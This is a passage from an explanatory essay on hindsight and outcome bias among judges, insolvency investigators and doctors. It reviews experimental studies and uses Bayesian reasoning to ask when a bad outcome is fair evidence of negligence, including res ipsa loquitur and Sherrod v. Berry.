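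Dixon's other experiments found stronger effects from facts about the defendant. Participants assigned harsher punishment to a drug dealer who owned a gun than to a hunter who had been negligent in the same way, and to mothers who had engaged in socially disapproved behaviour. A single thesis cannot establish that outcomes matter less than character in these trials. Reading a written summary is also a poor substitute for hearing weeks of testimony about dead children. But Dixon's results, together with Groebe's rerun of the drawbridge case, in which verdicts changed but risk estimates did not, are a reason to doubt that a juror's estimate of risk reliably predicts her verdict.

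## Are judges and professional reviewers affected too?

In most countries, judges decide negligence claims without a jury. Other professionals assess conduct before a case reaches court, as when insolvency lawyers investigate failed companies or doctors review the treatment of patients who died. All of them have training and experience that mock jurors lack. That may not help much, since a meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found no difference in hindsight bias between experts and non-experts. But studies of legal professionals are scarce, and their results are mixed.

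### Judges predicting an appeal

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich ran the best-known test, reported in *Inside the Judicial Mind* (2001). They gave 167 magistrate judges from US federal trial courts problems designed to produce five common errors of judgment. In the hindsight problem, the judges learned how an appeal had ended and had to say which result they would have predicted. Knowing the result significantly affected their answers.

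The judges made all five errors. They seemed somewhat less prone than laypeople to two of them, but not to hindsight bias, even though predicting appeals is close to their daily work. The experiment shows that judges are subject to hindsight bias, but it does not show that the bias changes their findings of negligence, because nobody's carelessness was in question.

### The railroad case, decided by judges

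Hastie and Viscusi made a more direct comparison in *What Juries Can't Do Well* (1998). They gave the case of the railroad with the hazardous track to 95 state judges, including some from appeal courts and state supreme courts. About half judged it in foresight and the others in hindsight. In this version, the order to stop had not yet taken effect, so the railroad was operating legally and the judges had no reason to punish it for defiance.

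In foresight, 15% of the judges decided against the railroad, compared with 25% in hindsight. This 10-point gap was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the 34-point gap among the 277 citizens who served as mock jurors. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that courts should rely more on judges for such decisions. They also said a larger sample of judges would almost certainly have produced a significant effect.

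Hindsight changed the judges' estimates of risk more than their verdicts. On average, they put the probability of a serious accident at 20% in foresight and 36% in hindsight, a significant difference. Many judges who gave a high estimate still ruled for the railroad. Repairing the track would have cost $2.3 million and the accident caused $24 million of damage, so under the Hand formula the repair was worthwhile if the risk was above 9.6%. Yet none of the 23 hindsight judges who put the risk at 30% or lower ruled against the railroad, compared with 8 of the 11 who put it at 60% or higher.

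Punitive damages require something worse than negligence, so the judges had good reason to demand a higher risk. But a judge's estimate of the risk could then rise a long way without changing her ruling. Judges' rulings may be less steady in ordinary negligence claims, where the threshold is lower.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, disputes that the judges did better at all. Using unpublished figures that Hastie supplied, Lempert separated the citizens who had answered as jurors from those who had given their own opinion:

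| Group | Against the railroad, foresight | Against the railroad, hindsight | Estimated risk, foresight | Estimated risk, hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |
| Citizens answering as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Citizens giving their own opinion | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |

Knowing of the accident raised the estimates of those answering as jurors by 19 percentage points and those of the judges by 16, which is not a significant difference. It multiplied the odds by about 2.2 in both groups. The judges differed mainly in their estimates without knowledge of the accident. Lempert suggests that judges who sign up for a course in law and economics, as these had, may be friendlier to business than most.

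He is right about the estimates of risk, but the sample is too small to show whether he is right about verdicts. The 95% confidence interval for the judges' 10-point gap runs from about −6 to 26 points, which includes the 22-point gap among those answering as jurors.

Lempert also found differences between the foresight and hindsight materials that had nothing to do with the accident. Only the foresight group read that derailments usually do limited damage and that a typical train of a hundred cars carries a single tank of detergent, the cargo that later polluted the river. The hindsight group also learned that a court had already found the railroad negligent. Some of the shift in every group may therefore have been a reasonable response to different facts. Lempert had another reason to scrutinize the research, because Exxon had helped to fund it while appealing against a punitive award of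 about $5 billion for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He vouched for Hastie's integrity, but warned that a company with so much at stake can choose which questions get studied.

### Criminal negligence in Germany

In 2016, Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan tested how judges assess negligence. They recruited 84 German judges at training courses and gave them a description of a criminal case that either included or left out the harmful outcome. To convict someone of negligence, a German court must find that the person breached the duty of care and that it was foreseeable that the careless act would endanger others.

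Judges who knew of the harm found it significantly more foreseeable than judges who did not, and they judged the defendant negligent more often. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, Palo Alto University's summary of the study, quotes the researchers' explanation that the judges thought they would have foreseen the harm themselves and expected the same of the defendant. A mediation analysis supported this explanation, since the rise in perceived foreseeability accounted for the effect on negligence judgments.

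Oeberst and Goeckenjan found hindsight bias only when they asked judges how foreseeable the specific harm that occurred had been. When they asked about harm of any kind, the two groups' answers did not differ significantly. The researchers suspect that judges in the foresight group had to guess what "harm" meant, while the others thought of the harm they had just read about. The judges were young, 31 on average, and had one to eight years of trial experience.

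More experience might not have changed the result. Oeberst and Goeckenjan argue that hindsight bias comes from trying to work out why something happened, which judges are trained to do. They argue that people don't correct it by thinking harder, as they do with a snap judgment.

### Company directors and accounting regulators

Many of the people who investigate failed companies are specialists rather than judges. *Hindsight bias and outcome bias in judging directors’ liability* (Strohmaier, Pluut and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments with members of professional insolvency associations. Most were lawyers, trustees, accountants or consultants. Participants had about 20 years of experience on average, and more than four in five investigated or decided liability as part of their work.

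Participants read about Cees van Gelder, a new chief executive hired to save a struggling company. He draws up a rescue plan that shareholders consider very risky. In the first experiment, half of the 633 people in the analysis read only this. The others also learned that the company had gone bankrupt, its employees had lost their jobs and several suppliers had failed too.

Investigators who read no ending to the case rated the plan 4.83 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 11 (very bad), while those who read that it ended in bankruptcy rated it 6.19, a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations. Knowing of the bankruptcy also increased van Gelder's perceived legal responsibility, from 2.39 to 2.82 out of 7. But it raised the estimated probability of bankruptcy only from 48% to 52%. Outcome bias was therefore much stronger than hindsight bias here, since knowing the outcome changed investigators'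 opinion of the plan much more than their estimate of the odds.

The second experiment, with 836 people in the analysis, added a version in which the company survived, so that credit for success could be separated from blame for failure. On a scale from 1 (very good) to 7 (very bad), people rated the plan 3.63 when they were given no outcome, 4.46 when the company went bankrupt and 2.53 when it survived. Success improved the rating by 1.10 points and failure worsened it by 0.83. Comparing only the two outcomes would have shown a difference of 1.93 points, which overstates the effect of failure by more than double.

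In this second experiment, estimates of the probability of bankruptcy rose from 34% to 42%, but ratings of legal responsibility hardly changed (3.28 and 3.32). The wording may explain why. Strohmaier and colleagues asked the group with no ending how responsible van Gelder would be if the company went bankrupt, and this time they first showed that group the full description of the bankruptcy, so both groups had the same disaster in mind. The researchers had also dropped a question about negligence from the scale. The second experiment therefore casts doubt on the result of the first, but it does not show that judgments of legal responsibility are free of the bias.

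Some professionals were more affected than others. In the first experiment, those who believed strongly in free will marked the plan down by 1.79 points after the bankruptcy, compared with 0.95 for those whose belief was weak. A similar pattern appeared in the second experiment after bankruptcy, but not after success. Strohmaier and colleagues think that people who believe more strongly in free will are also keener to blame, and so look for faults once something has gone wrong. This explanation fits the results, but they did not measure the desire to blame directly.

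They also describe a 2017 experiment by Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde in which judges considered an action more intentional when its result was severely bad than when it was moderately bad. If this holds more widely, an outcome can affect judges' beliefs about a defendant's state of mind as well as about the risk.

Regulators have accused one another of hindsight bias. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) describes a case that followed the June 2020 collapse of Wirecard, a German financial technology company accused of accounting fraud. The European Securities and Markets Authority then reviewed how German enforcement bodies had handled the company and found deficiencies. One of those bodies, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, replied that the findings were "distorted by hindsight bias".

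The reply is only partly convincing. The *Financial Times* had questioned Wirecard's accounts in April 2015 and published allegations of invented clients in 2019, so a critic who relies on those articles is using information that the enforcers had at the time. Hindsight may still lead critics to exaggerate how clearly the warnings stood out from unfounded allegations against other companies. Researchers could give regulators the same files with and without news of the collapse, but nobody can repeat the real review with people who have never heard of Wirecard.

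Bigus and Georgiou build a mathematical model of auditors' liability, so they assume the bias instead of measuring it. In the model, an auditor who puts in effort x misses a company's bad condition with probability 1/(1 + x). A biased judge credits the auditor with less effort than the records show. If the auditor's effort was 4, the true chance of a miss was 20%. A judge who credits an effort of 3 estimates it at 25%, and may find the auditor negligent for work that met the standard.

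### Doctors reviewing other doctors

Medical research on the problem goes back to a 1991 study by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, in which reviewers judged care inadequate more often when the patient's injury was permanent than when it was temporary. The study compared only injuries of different severity, so it does not show how the reviewers would have rated the care if they had not known of any injury.

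In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (2024), Plaum, Visser and colleagues sent four cases to Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners, and 191 took part. The care described ranged from excellent to poor by a standard set in advance. For each case, a physician was told of a good outcome, a bad outcome or no outcome, then judged whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been.

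| Case and quality of care | Called adequate: no outcome | Good outcome | Bad outcome | Estimated risk: no outcome | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache, excellent | No significant difference | | | 7% | 7% | 8% |
| Abdominal pain, good | 84% | 88% | 44% | 15% | 20% | 32% |
| Trauma, below average | 31% | 43% | 9% | 32% | 32% | 44% |
| Chest pain, poor | 8% | 24% | 5% | 49% | 38% | 62% |

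The effect of the outcome depended on the quality of the care. In the abdominal case, most physicians who didn't know the outcome approved of the care. A bad outcome cut approval by 40 percentage points, while a good one raised it by only 4. In the chest pain case, few physicians approved without knowing the outcome, so a bad outcome could hardly lower approval, but a good one tripled it. Hospitals that review only cases that ended badly will therefore judge some sound decisions too harshly and miss poor care that happened to end well.

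Excellent care was an exception to this. Plaum and colleagues think physicians recognised that the bad outcome in the headache case was very rare, whichever version they had read. An earlier American study using the same cases had found a similar pattern. This exception also resembles the result for the unarmed father in the story by Nobes and colleagues.

Experience did not reduce the physicians' bias. Neither their years in practice nor their specialty affected their ratings. However, only one of the 191 had served on a medical disciplinary committee, so the study provides little evidence about people who review conduct regularly.

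Supervisors of trainee doctors regularly review conduct, and they showed the same bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* (2025), van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues asked 62 supervisors of general-practice trainees to evaluate a trainee's reasoning in six cases, three with good outcomes and three with bad ones. Each case had two plausible diagnoses, and the trainee considered only one. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers on antibiotics or gets worse because there was a clot.

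Supervisors gave the trainee an average of 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient did not. Dutch schools and universities use the same scale, with 6 as the lowest pass, so the average score for the same reasoning fell from a pass to a fail. Supervisors also criticised the trainee more when the patient did not recover, listing an average of 2.35 negative points per case against 1.80. Writing out their reasons did not correct the bias, as their scores did not change significantly when they rated the trainees again afterwards.

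The comments gave little sign of it, since about 97% of the points concerned the trainee's reasoning and hardly any mentioned what happened to the patient. A reader of such a review would see criticisms of specific steps and could not tell that there would have been fewer if the outcome had been better. Van Sassen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Zwaan and others, in which physicians found twice as many errors in an ambiguous case when the diagnosis turned out wrong as when it turned out right, although the diagnostic process was identical.

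A study of psychiatric care suggests how reviewers find those extra errors. In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) held discussions with doctors in England and Wales about a real patient. Halfway through, they revealed one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Doctors who learned of a homicide gave more weight than before to passages about risk to others. Those who learned that nothing had happened thought much better of the original plan. The results are preliminary and come from only ten participants, but Fischhoff's readers reweighed the facts of the Gurkha war in the same way. Learning the outcome changed how the doctors appraised the case, but not the treatment they would have chosen themselves.

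### When the reviewer defines the standard of care

Jurors can judge careful driving from their own experience, but not careful surgery or auditing, so the parties call experts to describe what a competent member of the profession would have done. The expert usually knows the outcome. If that knowledge lowers her opinion of the defendant's care, the jury hears a biased opinion as evidence of the professional standard. Even jurors who managed to ignore the outcome would then be influenced by it through her testimony.

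The parties' freedom to choose their experts can make this worse. Suppose a patient's lawyer consults three physicians with the same views as those in the abdominal pain case, and needs only one who will call the care inadequate. The chance of finding one would be about 41% if none of them knew the outcome, and over 90% if all of them knew it was bad. Survey answers are not sworn testimony, and the defendant can call experts too. But the claimant's lawyer usually consults an expert before deciding whether to sue, and the defendant's insurer does the same before deciding whether to settle, so biased reviews can affect cases that never reach a jury.

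Deferring to professional custom only partly protects courts from hindsight and outcome bias, because they still need a witness to say what the custom was and whether the defendant followed it.

### Rulings on police searches

Judges do much better at one task that seems likely to produce hindsight bias. In the United States, police generally need probable cause to search for evidence, meaning good enough reason to think that they will find it. Sometimes a judge decides whether they have it before the search, when the police ask for a warrant. Other times the police search without a warrant, and a judge decides afterwards whether the court may use what they found. The legal standard is the same, but the judge who rules after the search knows what the police found.

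In *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight* (2011), Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich asked 900 state and federal judges to assess hypothetical searches in three experiments. Some judges knew the result of the search and others did not. Those who knew were worse at assessing how likely the search had been to succeed, as hindsight bias predicts, but the two groups made similar rulings on probable cause. The researchers called the similar rulings surprising.

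This experiment, with 900 judges, is much larger than any of the others on judges, so a lack of statistical power is unlikely to explain the finding. A general ability to disregard information does not explain it either. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) found that judges struggled to disregard information they were legally required to disregard, but the result of a police search was an exception there too.

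The legal standard alone does not protect people from the bias either, as Casper, Benedict and Perry showed in a 1989 experiment with students and potential jurors. *Search and Reflect* (Marshall, Brank and Groscup, 2024), a study of warrantless vehicle searches, reports that participants found probable cause more often when they knew the outcome, even if it was a surprise.

The judges' advantage probably comes from their use of precedent. American courts have ruled on thousands of searches, and a judge can compare the facts with earlier decisions about, say, an informant's tip or the smell of drugs. She can then rule without estimating how likely the search was to succeed, so an error in that estimate need not affect her ruling. She also faces the risk of hindsight bias repeatedly, because defendants ask courts to exclude evidence only when the police have found some.

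A negligence claim gives the judge less guidance, because "reasonable care" covers everything from wiring to surgery and there may be no earlier decision about the precaution in dispute. Foreseeability is also part of the legal test, so a judge who overestimates it is already closer to finding the defendant negligent.

### Why professionals resist in some tasks and not in others

Professional training does not seem to prevent bias in estimates of probability. Knowing the outcome distorted the estimates of the American judges, the insolvency specialists and the Dutch physicians, except in the headache case. Whether the final decision also changed depended largely on how closely it was tied to the estimate and whether the professional had another basis for the decision.

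Rulings on searches have such a basis in precedent. In the railroad case, most judges set the required level of risk so high that even a moderately exaggerated estimate fell below it. The headache patient's treatment was excellent, so physicians had little to criticise. By contrast, the German judges had to decide whether the outcome was foreseeable, and the doctors and insolvency specialists gave an overall rating with no fixed criteria, so the outcome could influence how they weighed each fact. The 235 psychiatrists, whose estimates of risk changed but whose findings of negligence did not, may also have been comparing the care with ordinary practice, though this is a guess.

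This explanation rests on comparisons between studies that differ in many other ways, including the country, the type of case and the number of participants. Giving the same judges both a search case and a negligence claim would be a more direct test, but none of these experiments did that. If the explanation is right, judges should do nearly as well in a negligence case as in a search case when a specific rule covers the conduct, such as a required interval between inspections. They should do worst when the only question is whether somebody should have foreseen the accident.

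## When is a bad outcome fair evidence of bad conduct?

Some of the effect that an outcome has on jurors and judges may be sound reasoning, although researchers mostly count all of it as error in their experiments. Badly built bridges collapse more often than well-built ones, so a collapse is a reason to think worse of the builder. Roese and Vohs note that it can be hard to convince experienced decision-makers that hindsight bias exists, because it resembles ordinary learning from experience. To tell the two apart, a court has to know how much an outcome can prove.

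In *Hindsight Evidence*, Wittlin (2016) uses the title phrase to mean an outcome offered as proof of how risky or how careful the earlier conduct was. She proposes that American courts treat such an outcome as relevant if it would be more likely on one side's account of the facts than on the other's. Bad decisions generally lead to bad outcomes more often than good decisions do, so she thinks courts should consider outcomes more often than they do now.

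### Weighing an outcome with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule describes how a perfectly consistent person would revise a belief given new evidence. It is simplest to state in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4.

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that someone was careless and the evidence is that harm occurred:

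likelihood ratio = P(harm if careless) / P(harm if careful)

Suppose the warehouse owner says that an electrician inspected the wiring, but he has no record of it. Before considering the fire, a juror thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner neglected the wiring. If 10% of careless owners have a fire, compared with 2% of careful ones, the likelihood ratio is 5, and the fire raises the odds of neglect from 1/4 to 5/4, a probability of about 56%. Equivalently, among 1,000 such owners, the 200 careless ones have 20 fires and the 800 careful ones have 16, so careless owners account for 20 of the 36 fires.

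Now suppose that 8% of careful owners have a fire too, perhaps because arson and lightning cause most fires in the area. Careless owners still have 20 fires, but careful owners now have 64. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.25, and the odds rise only to 5/16, a probability of about 24%. A claimant in a civil case generally has to show that negligence is more likely than not. On these invented figures, the fire alone would meet that standard in the first area, but in the second it would barely raise the probability of negligence.

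The two cases differ only in how often careful people suffer the same harm, and jurors may not think to ask about that. Wittlin cites an experiment by Ruth Beyth-Marom and Baruch Fischhoff in which people did not look for information about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false, but used it when given it. A juror who considers only how often neglected wiring catches fire would treat both cases alike.

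The starting odds also matter. Richard Posner, a federal judge, and the legal scholar Edward Cheng have argued that an unbiased juror should start a civil case at even odds. The evidence in the second area, though weak, would then raise the probability of carelessness to 56%, enough for the claimant to win. Wittlin prefers to start with the actual rate of wrongdoing in the population and then adjust for the harm. The injury is evidence of carelessness even though every negligence claim involves one and it can't distinguish one claim from another. Drivers who collided while changing lanes, for example, were careless more often than all the drivers who changed lanes that day.

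Her approach is more accurate, as long as jurors count the injury only once. A juror who assumes that defendants have usually done something wrong, because otherwise they would not be in court, has already counted the injury and would count it again by treating it as further evidence.

The size and type of harm can also be evidence of bad conduct. Wittlin compares three advisers whose clients asked for safe investments and lost 2%, 40% and 99% of their money. Competent advisers often make small losses but seldom large ones, so the larger losses are stronger evidence of bad management. But a less severe harm can be stronger evidence than a worse one. A sponge left inside a patient is much stronger evidence of negligence than a fatal heart attack after surgery, because careful teams almost never leave sponges behind, while a patient may die of a heart attack even after careful surgery.

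### Res ipsa loquitur

Courts treat some accidents as evidence of negligence in themselves. This rule is called res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", and it dates from *Byrne v. Boadle*, an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a window onto a man in the street. He could not say what anyone in the building had done wrong, but barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them carefully.

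Under the modern American version of res ipsa loquitur, a jury may find negligence without proof of any specific careless act if the accident is a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. The jury does not have to make that finding. Courts have applied the rule to surgical instruments left inside patients, cars that ran off empty roads, and livestock that escaped onto a public street.

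By Bayes' rule, if the juror's starting probability of carelessness is 20%, the likelihood ratio must exceed 4 to make carelessness more likely than not. If she starts at 1%, it must exceed 99. A rare accident is not evidence either way if careful and careless people suffer it equally often, because its likelihood ratio is then 1.

The rule was also meant to make defendants produce their evidence, since they risked losing if they didn't. In the nineteenth century, an injured person had few ways to get that evidence before trial. Most American courts no longer require the defendant to have better access to the facts for the rule to apply. Wittlin argues that courts would have much less need for a separate rule if they gave all outcomes their proper weight. She also thinks that admitting outcomes more widely would still encourage people to produce better evidence, since a careful owner accused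 because of a fire has good reason to find the electrician who inspected his wiring.

### From the outcome to the risk, and from the risk to the person

In the warehouse case, the juror did not know what the owner had done. Often, though, people agree on what the defendant did and dispute only whether he should have recognised the danger. The outcome can then count against him only if it shows that the risk was higher than he thought, and the higher risk shows that his estimate was unreasonable.

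Wittlin illustrates how a bad outcome can be evidence of risk with an exploding toaster, which is more likely to come from a dangerous model than from a safe one. How strong this evidence is depends on how the toaster came to a court's attention. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, with a 1 in 10,000 chance that any given toaster explodes, and for the other models the chance is one in a million. If an inspector tests a single toaster and it explodes, the probability that the model is dangerous rises from 10% to about 92%. But suppose the company has sold a million toasters and the court knows only that at least one exploded. That would happen 63% of the time even with a safe model, so the probability rises only to about 15%.

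Strong evidence that a risk was high may not be evidence that the person who took it behaved badly. Suppose the cable in the warehouse had a manufacturing fault that no electrician could have found. The fire proves that the wiring was dangerous, but even a careful owner would have missed the fault. If the fault had left scorch marks, a careful owner would have been more likely to notice the danger, and the fire would be some evidence that there were marks to see.

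A bad outcome also isn't evidence of bad conduct when the evaluator already knows everything the person knew. Wittlin imagines a father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at roulette, with a 52.6% chance of losing. The evaluator learns nothing more from the result about the odds or what the father knew, so the result can't show whether the bet was prudent. Someone who condemns the bet only if the father loses shows outcome bias. The same applies to the physician in Baron and Hershey's surgery case if the reader believes the 8% death rate and knows everything the physician knew.

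For this reason Wittlin separates facts from judgment. An outcome can be evidence of facts, such as what the defendant knew and did, but it can't settle the judgment of how much risk a reasonable person may accept. If one treatment costs $1,000,000 and saves 25% of patients, and another costs $50,000 and saves 15%, a court can't learn from one patient's death which offers the better balance of cost and benefit.

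In the hardest cases, which fall between these two, the facts are clear but jurors must decide how dangerous they would have looked to a reasonable person. If the law leaves this to the jury's common sense, the outcome should not raise the standard. But a trained professional may notice things that jurors would not, and then the outcome can be evidence of what she should have noticed. Wittlin adds that an outcome can help show whether a profession accepts a practice, since accepted practices generally have better outcomes than rejected ones.

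### Was it relevant that Ronald Sherrod was unarmed?

Judges on the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, disagreed about these inferences in *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988). In December 1979, police officer Willie Berry stopped a car in Joliet, Illinois, because he suspected the passenger of a robbery. He and his partner drew their guns and ordered both men to raise their hands. The driver, Ronald Sherrod, then moved a hand towards his coat, and Berry shot him dead. Berry testified that the movement was quick, as if Sherrod were reaching for a weapon.

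Sherrod's father sued for excessive force, and the jury, which knew that Sherrod had been unarmed, awarded $1,601,700. The legal question was whether a reasonable officer who knew what Berry knew at the time would have fired. On appeal, eight of eleven judges voted for a new trial, seven of them because they considered it irrelevant that Sherrod was unarmed. Judge Coffey wrote for the majority that if the jury learned this, it "would possess more information than the officer possessed".

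Judge Cummings replied in dissent that the jury first had to work out what Berry had seen. The witnesses had described Sherrod's movement in conflicting ways, and some had contradicted themselves. Berry's partner had said he had no doubt that Sherrod was reaching for a weapon, but also that he had not felt in danger and had relaxed his finger from the trigger. Sherrod had no gun, which made some versions of the movement more probable than others.

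Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of drivers who make a sudden grabbing movement at a police stop are armed, compared with 10% of those who reach slowly into a coat. A driver is then 2.25 times as likely to be unarmed if he reached slowly (90% against 40%). A juror who had considered both versions equally likely should, on learning that the driver was unarmed, put the slow one at about 69%. She is using the contents of the coat as evidence of what Berry saw, not blaming him for failing to know what was in it.

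The majority accepted that if an officer testified to seeing a shiny metal object like a gun, the absence of any weapon would be admissible to challenge his testimony. But Berry had described only a quick movement, which an empty pocket does not contradict. Cummings answered that evidence can make testimony less credible without contradicting it. He was right, because the missing gun is still evidence against a quick movement, though it may be weaker evidence than it would be against a shiny object.

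In 2011 the same court let an officer support his account with a fact he could not have known at the time. The Illinois State Bar Association's case summary, *Common v. City of Chicago* (2011), reports that a man shot by police had five bags of cocaine in his mouth. The officer had not known about the bags, but they made it more believable that the man had behaved evasively. Cummings wanted to draw the same inference, from a later discovery to how someone had moved.

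Wittlin sides with Cummings and points out that courts have admitted similar evidence for over a century when a private citizen claims self-defence. If the accused says that the dead man was reaching for a weapon, the prosecution may prove that he had none. She suspects that courts treat police differently because they want to defer to them.

Cummings and Wittlin have the better argument on relevance. The majority left the jury to decide whether Berry was telling the truth, but withheld a fact that bore on that question. Its reasoning would be sound if a clear video had shown the movement, because the absence of a gun would then be irrelevant to whether Berry was telling the truth about it.

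Judge Flaum raised a stronger objection. He agreed that the evidence was relevant but thought it too prejudicial. American federal judges may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence, and Flaum believed that the news had probably swayed the jury's emotions. He would have ordered a new trial on that ground, but voted to let the verdict stand because Berry's lawyers had not made this objection in the trial court and it was too late to make it on appeal. The majority failed to separate the question of whether a fact is evidence from the question of whether jurors will give it the right weight.

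### Hedden's defence of hindsight

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a broader argument. Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, published in 2019, describes the phenomenon as being more confident that some body of evidence supported a claim when one knows that the claim is true. In symbols:

P(S > t | H) > P(S > t)

H is the claim, for example that a train will derail. S is how strongly the evidence available beforehand supported H, and t is any threshold for strong support. The formula means that learning of the derailment makes a person more confident that the earlier evidence strongly supported it. Hindsight bias usually means overestimating, but this definition does not require any error, so part of the dispute is about words. Hedden's substantive claim is that the shift is often perfectly rational, for two reasons.

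One reason a bad outcome can be fair evidence of bad conduct is that people who judge a decision later rarely have all the evidence that was available when it was made. A therapist, for example, sees and hears things that no written summary can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so if the patient became violent, the therapist's private impressions probably gave more warning than one would otherwise assume. This could explain part of LaBine and LaBine's result. Wittlin reports that 24% of participants who read that the patient became violent found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those who read no ending.

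Hedden's other reason applies even to someone who has all the same evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence supports. He imagines an analyst who is studying data on a chemical and a rare cancer but can't remember how to write one step of the formula. Under one version, an exposed person has a 99.9% chance of developing the cancer, and under the other the chance is 0.1%. If an exposed person then develops the cancer, the analyst should become far more confident in the version that gave 99.9%.

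He supports this with the general point that if A makes B more likely, then B makes A more likely. Most philosophers accept that a person should become more confident in a claim when she learns that her evidence strongly supports it. It follows that when she learns that the claim is true, she should become more confident that her evidence strongly supported it.

A juror in the warehouse case could reason in this way. Suppose she can't decide whether the evidence before the fire indicated a 1% risk or a 4% risk, and considers the two equally likely. A fire is four times as likely if the risk was 4%, so after hearing of one she should put the probability of the higher figure at 80%. Her average estimate rises from 2.5% to 3.4%. If she had been 95% sure that the risk was only 1%, it would rise only from 1.15% to about 1.5%. In general, the justified rise is

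variance of the possible risks / average of the possible risks

so it depends on how unsure she was to begin with. Someone certain of the risk should not change her estimate at all.

The formula also gives a rough check on the experiments. In Fischhoff's first experiment, being told that the British had won raised readers' estimate of the chance of a British victory from 34% to 57%. A rise that large is justified only if the reader was unsure what chance the passage supported, by about 28 percentage points in either direction (one standard deviation). That is a lot of doubt, but not unreasonable after reading 150 words about an obscure war. A juror who has heard days of expert testimony about a risk should usually have less doubt.

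Hedden's second reason is also weaker in negligence cases than it appears. A court asks what a reasonable person would have made of the evidence, which may differ from what the evidence supported. If jurors with expert help can't tell whether the wiring records indicated danger, an ordinary owner probably couldn't either. Hedden replies that people's confidence usually matches their evidence at least roughly, so an outcome is also a clue to what people believed beforehand. That reply is reasonable when the evidence is easy to interpret, but much less so when it is difficult, as it is in the cases this argument depends on.

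He does not claim that every shift is rational. People may change their estimates by more than the outcome justifies, or change them to protect their self-esteem. But he warns that if the shift often improves accuracy, hiding outcomes from jurors or training them to resist hindsight may make their judgments less accurate.

### What an experiment has to rule out

Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, defends the psychologists. He restates Hedden's main insights as two principles and argues that researchers often already recognise them and use them to design studies and interpret results. He concludes there is ample evidence for both biases. Some studies support his description of the field. Baron and Hershey recognised that an outcome can reveal hidden facts, and used a roulette wheel to rule this out. Wittlin quotes Hastie and colleagues as saying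 that under many conditions learning from outcomes in this way "should not be called an error or a bias at all".

*Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias* replies more directly to Hedden, since Kneer and Skoczeń set out to show that the effect is a distortion instead of assuming it. Most people who saw both endings side by side thought the two women equally negligent, so they did not endorse the difference between the judgments of people who had read only one. Hedden could answer that the side-by-side version made it plain that the women had the same information, while someone who read only of the deaths might have suspected a warning that the story left out. But the story described a downpour that nobody saw coming, so readers had little reason to suspect a warning. The data make a purely rational explanation unlikely, but they don't show exactly how much of the effect is error.

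To show that participants made an error, an experimenter has to make the outcome worthless as evidence and ensure that they know it is. Assigning the endings at random makes them worthless as evidence, but doesn't tell participants so. Fischhoff's readers believed even the false endings, so they may have reasoned sensibly from bad information. If participants watched a coin toss decide which ending they would read, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and any effect on their estimates would be a mistake.

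Another method is to tell participants the exact risk and everything the decision-maker knew. Wittlin describes an experiment by Mark Kelman, David Fallas and Hilary Folger in which people who could easily calculate the odds did not change their estimates after learning the outcome. Hedden's argument predicts this, since people who already know the risk have nothing to learn from the outcome. Outcome bias is harder to defend this way, because it appeared in Baron and Hershey's gambles even though participants knew the odds.

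Researchers can also ask a question with a checkable answer. Fischhoff, for example, told students how a story ended and had them guess how likely that ending had seemed to others who had not been told it. Their guesses were too high. Wittlin considers it always irrational to misjudge what one would have known beforehand, but on Hedden's account an outcome is fair evidence of what other people expected. Over many true stories, using that evidence would improve people's guesses. A fair test would therefore use real events and their real outcomes, and compare how far people's guesses shift with the shift that Bayes' rule would justify.

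### Outcomes that the law counts on purpose

Courts also use outcomes for purposes other than evidence. Suppose two drivers look at their phones for the same three seconds, and one hits a cyclist while the other hits nobody. Only the driver who hit the cyclist can lose a negligence claim, because harm is an element of liability. The amount he owes depends on the cyclist's losses, so he will pay more for a broken spine than for a broken wrist. Neither rule implies that he was more careless than the other driver. Damages compensate someone for a loss, and the other driver caused none. Hindsight becomes a problem only if the injury affects the court's decision about whether he was careless.

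Contract law shows how easily these uses are confused. The parties to a contract may agree in advance on a sum that one will pay for breaking it, and courts generally enforce the agreement if the sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss. In a Massachusetts case that Wittlin cites, a buyer did not complete the purchase of a house for $355,000, and the seller then sold it to someone else for $360,000. Some courts would ignore that the seller lost nothing on the price. Others, including Wisconsin's supreme court, treat a large gap between the forecast and the actual loss as evidence that the forecast was unreasonable. Others refuse to enforce the agreement when there was no loss, even if the forecast was reasonable, because they think it unfair to make someone pay for nothing. In a 1933 case about ice-making machines, Learned Hand, the judge behind the Hand formula, wanted to use the actual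 loss as evidence, but his two colleagues considered it irrelevant.

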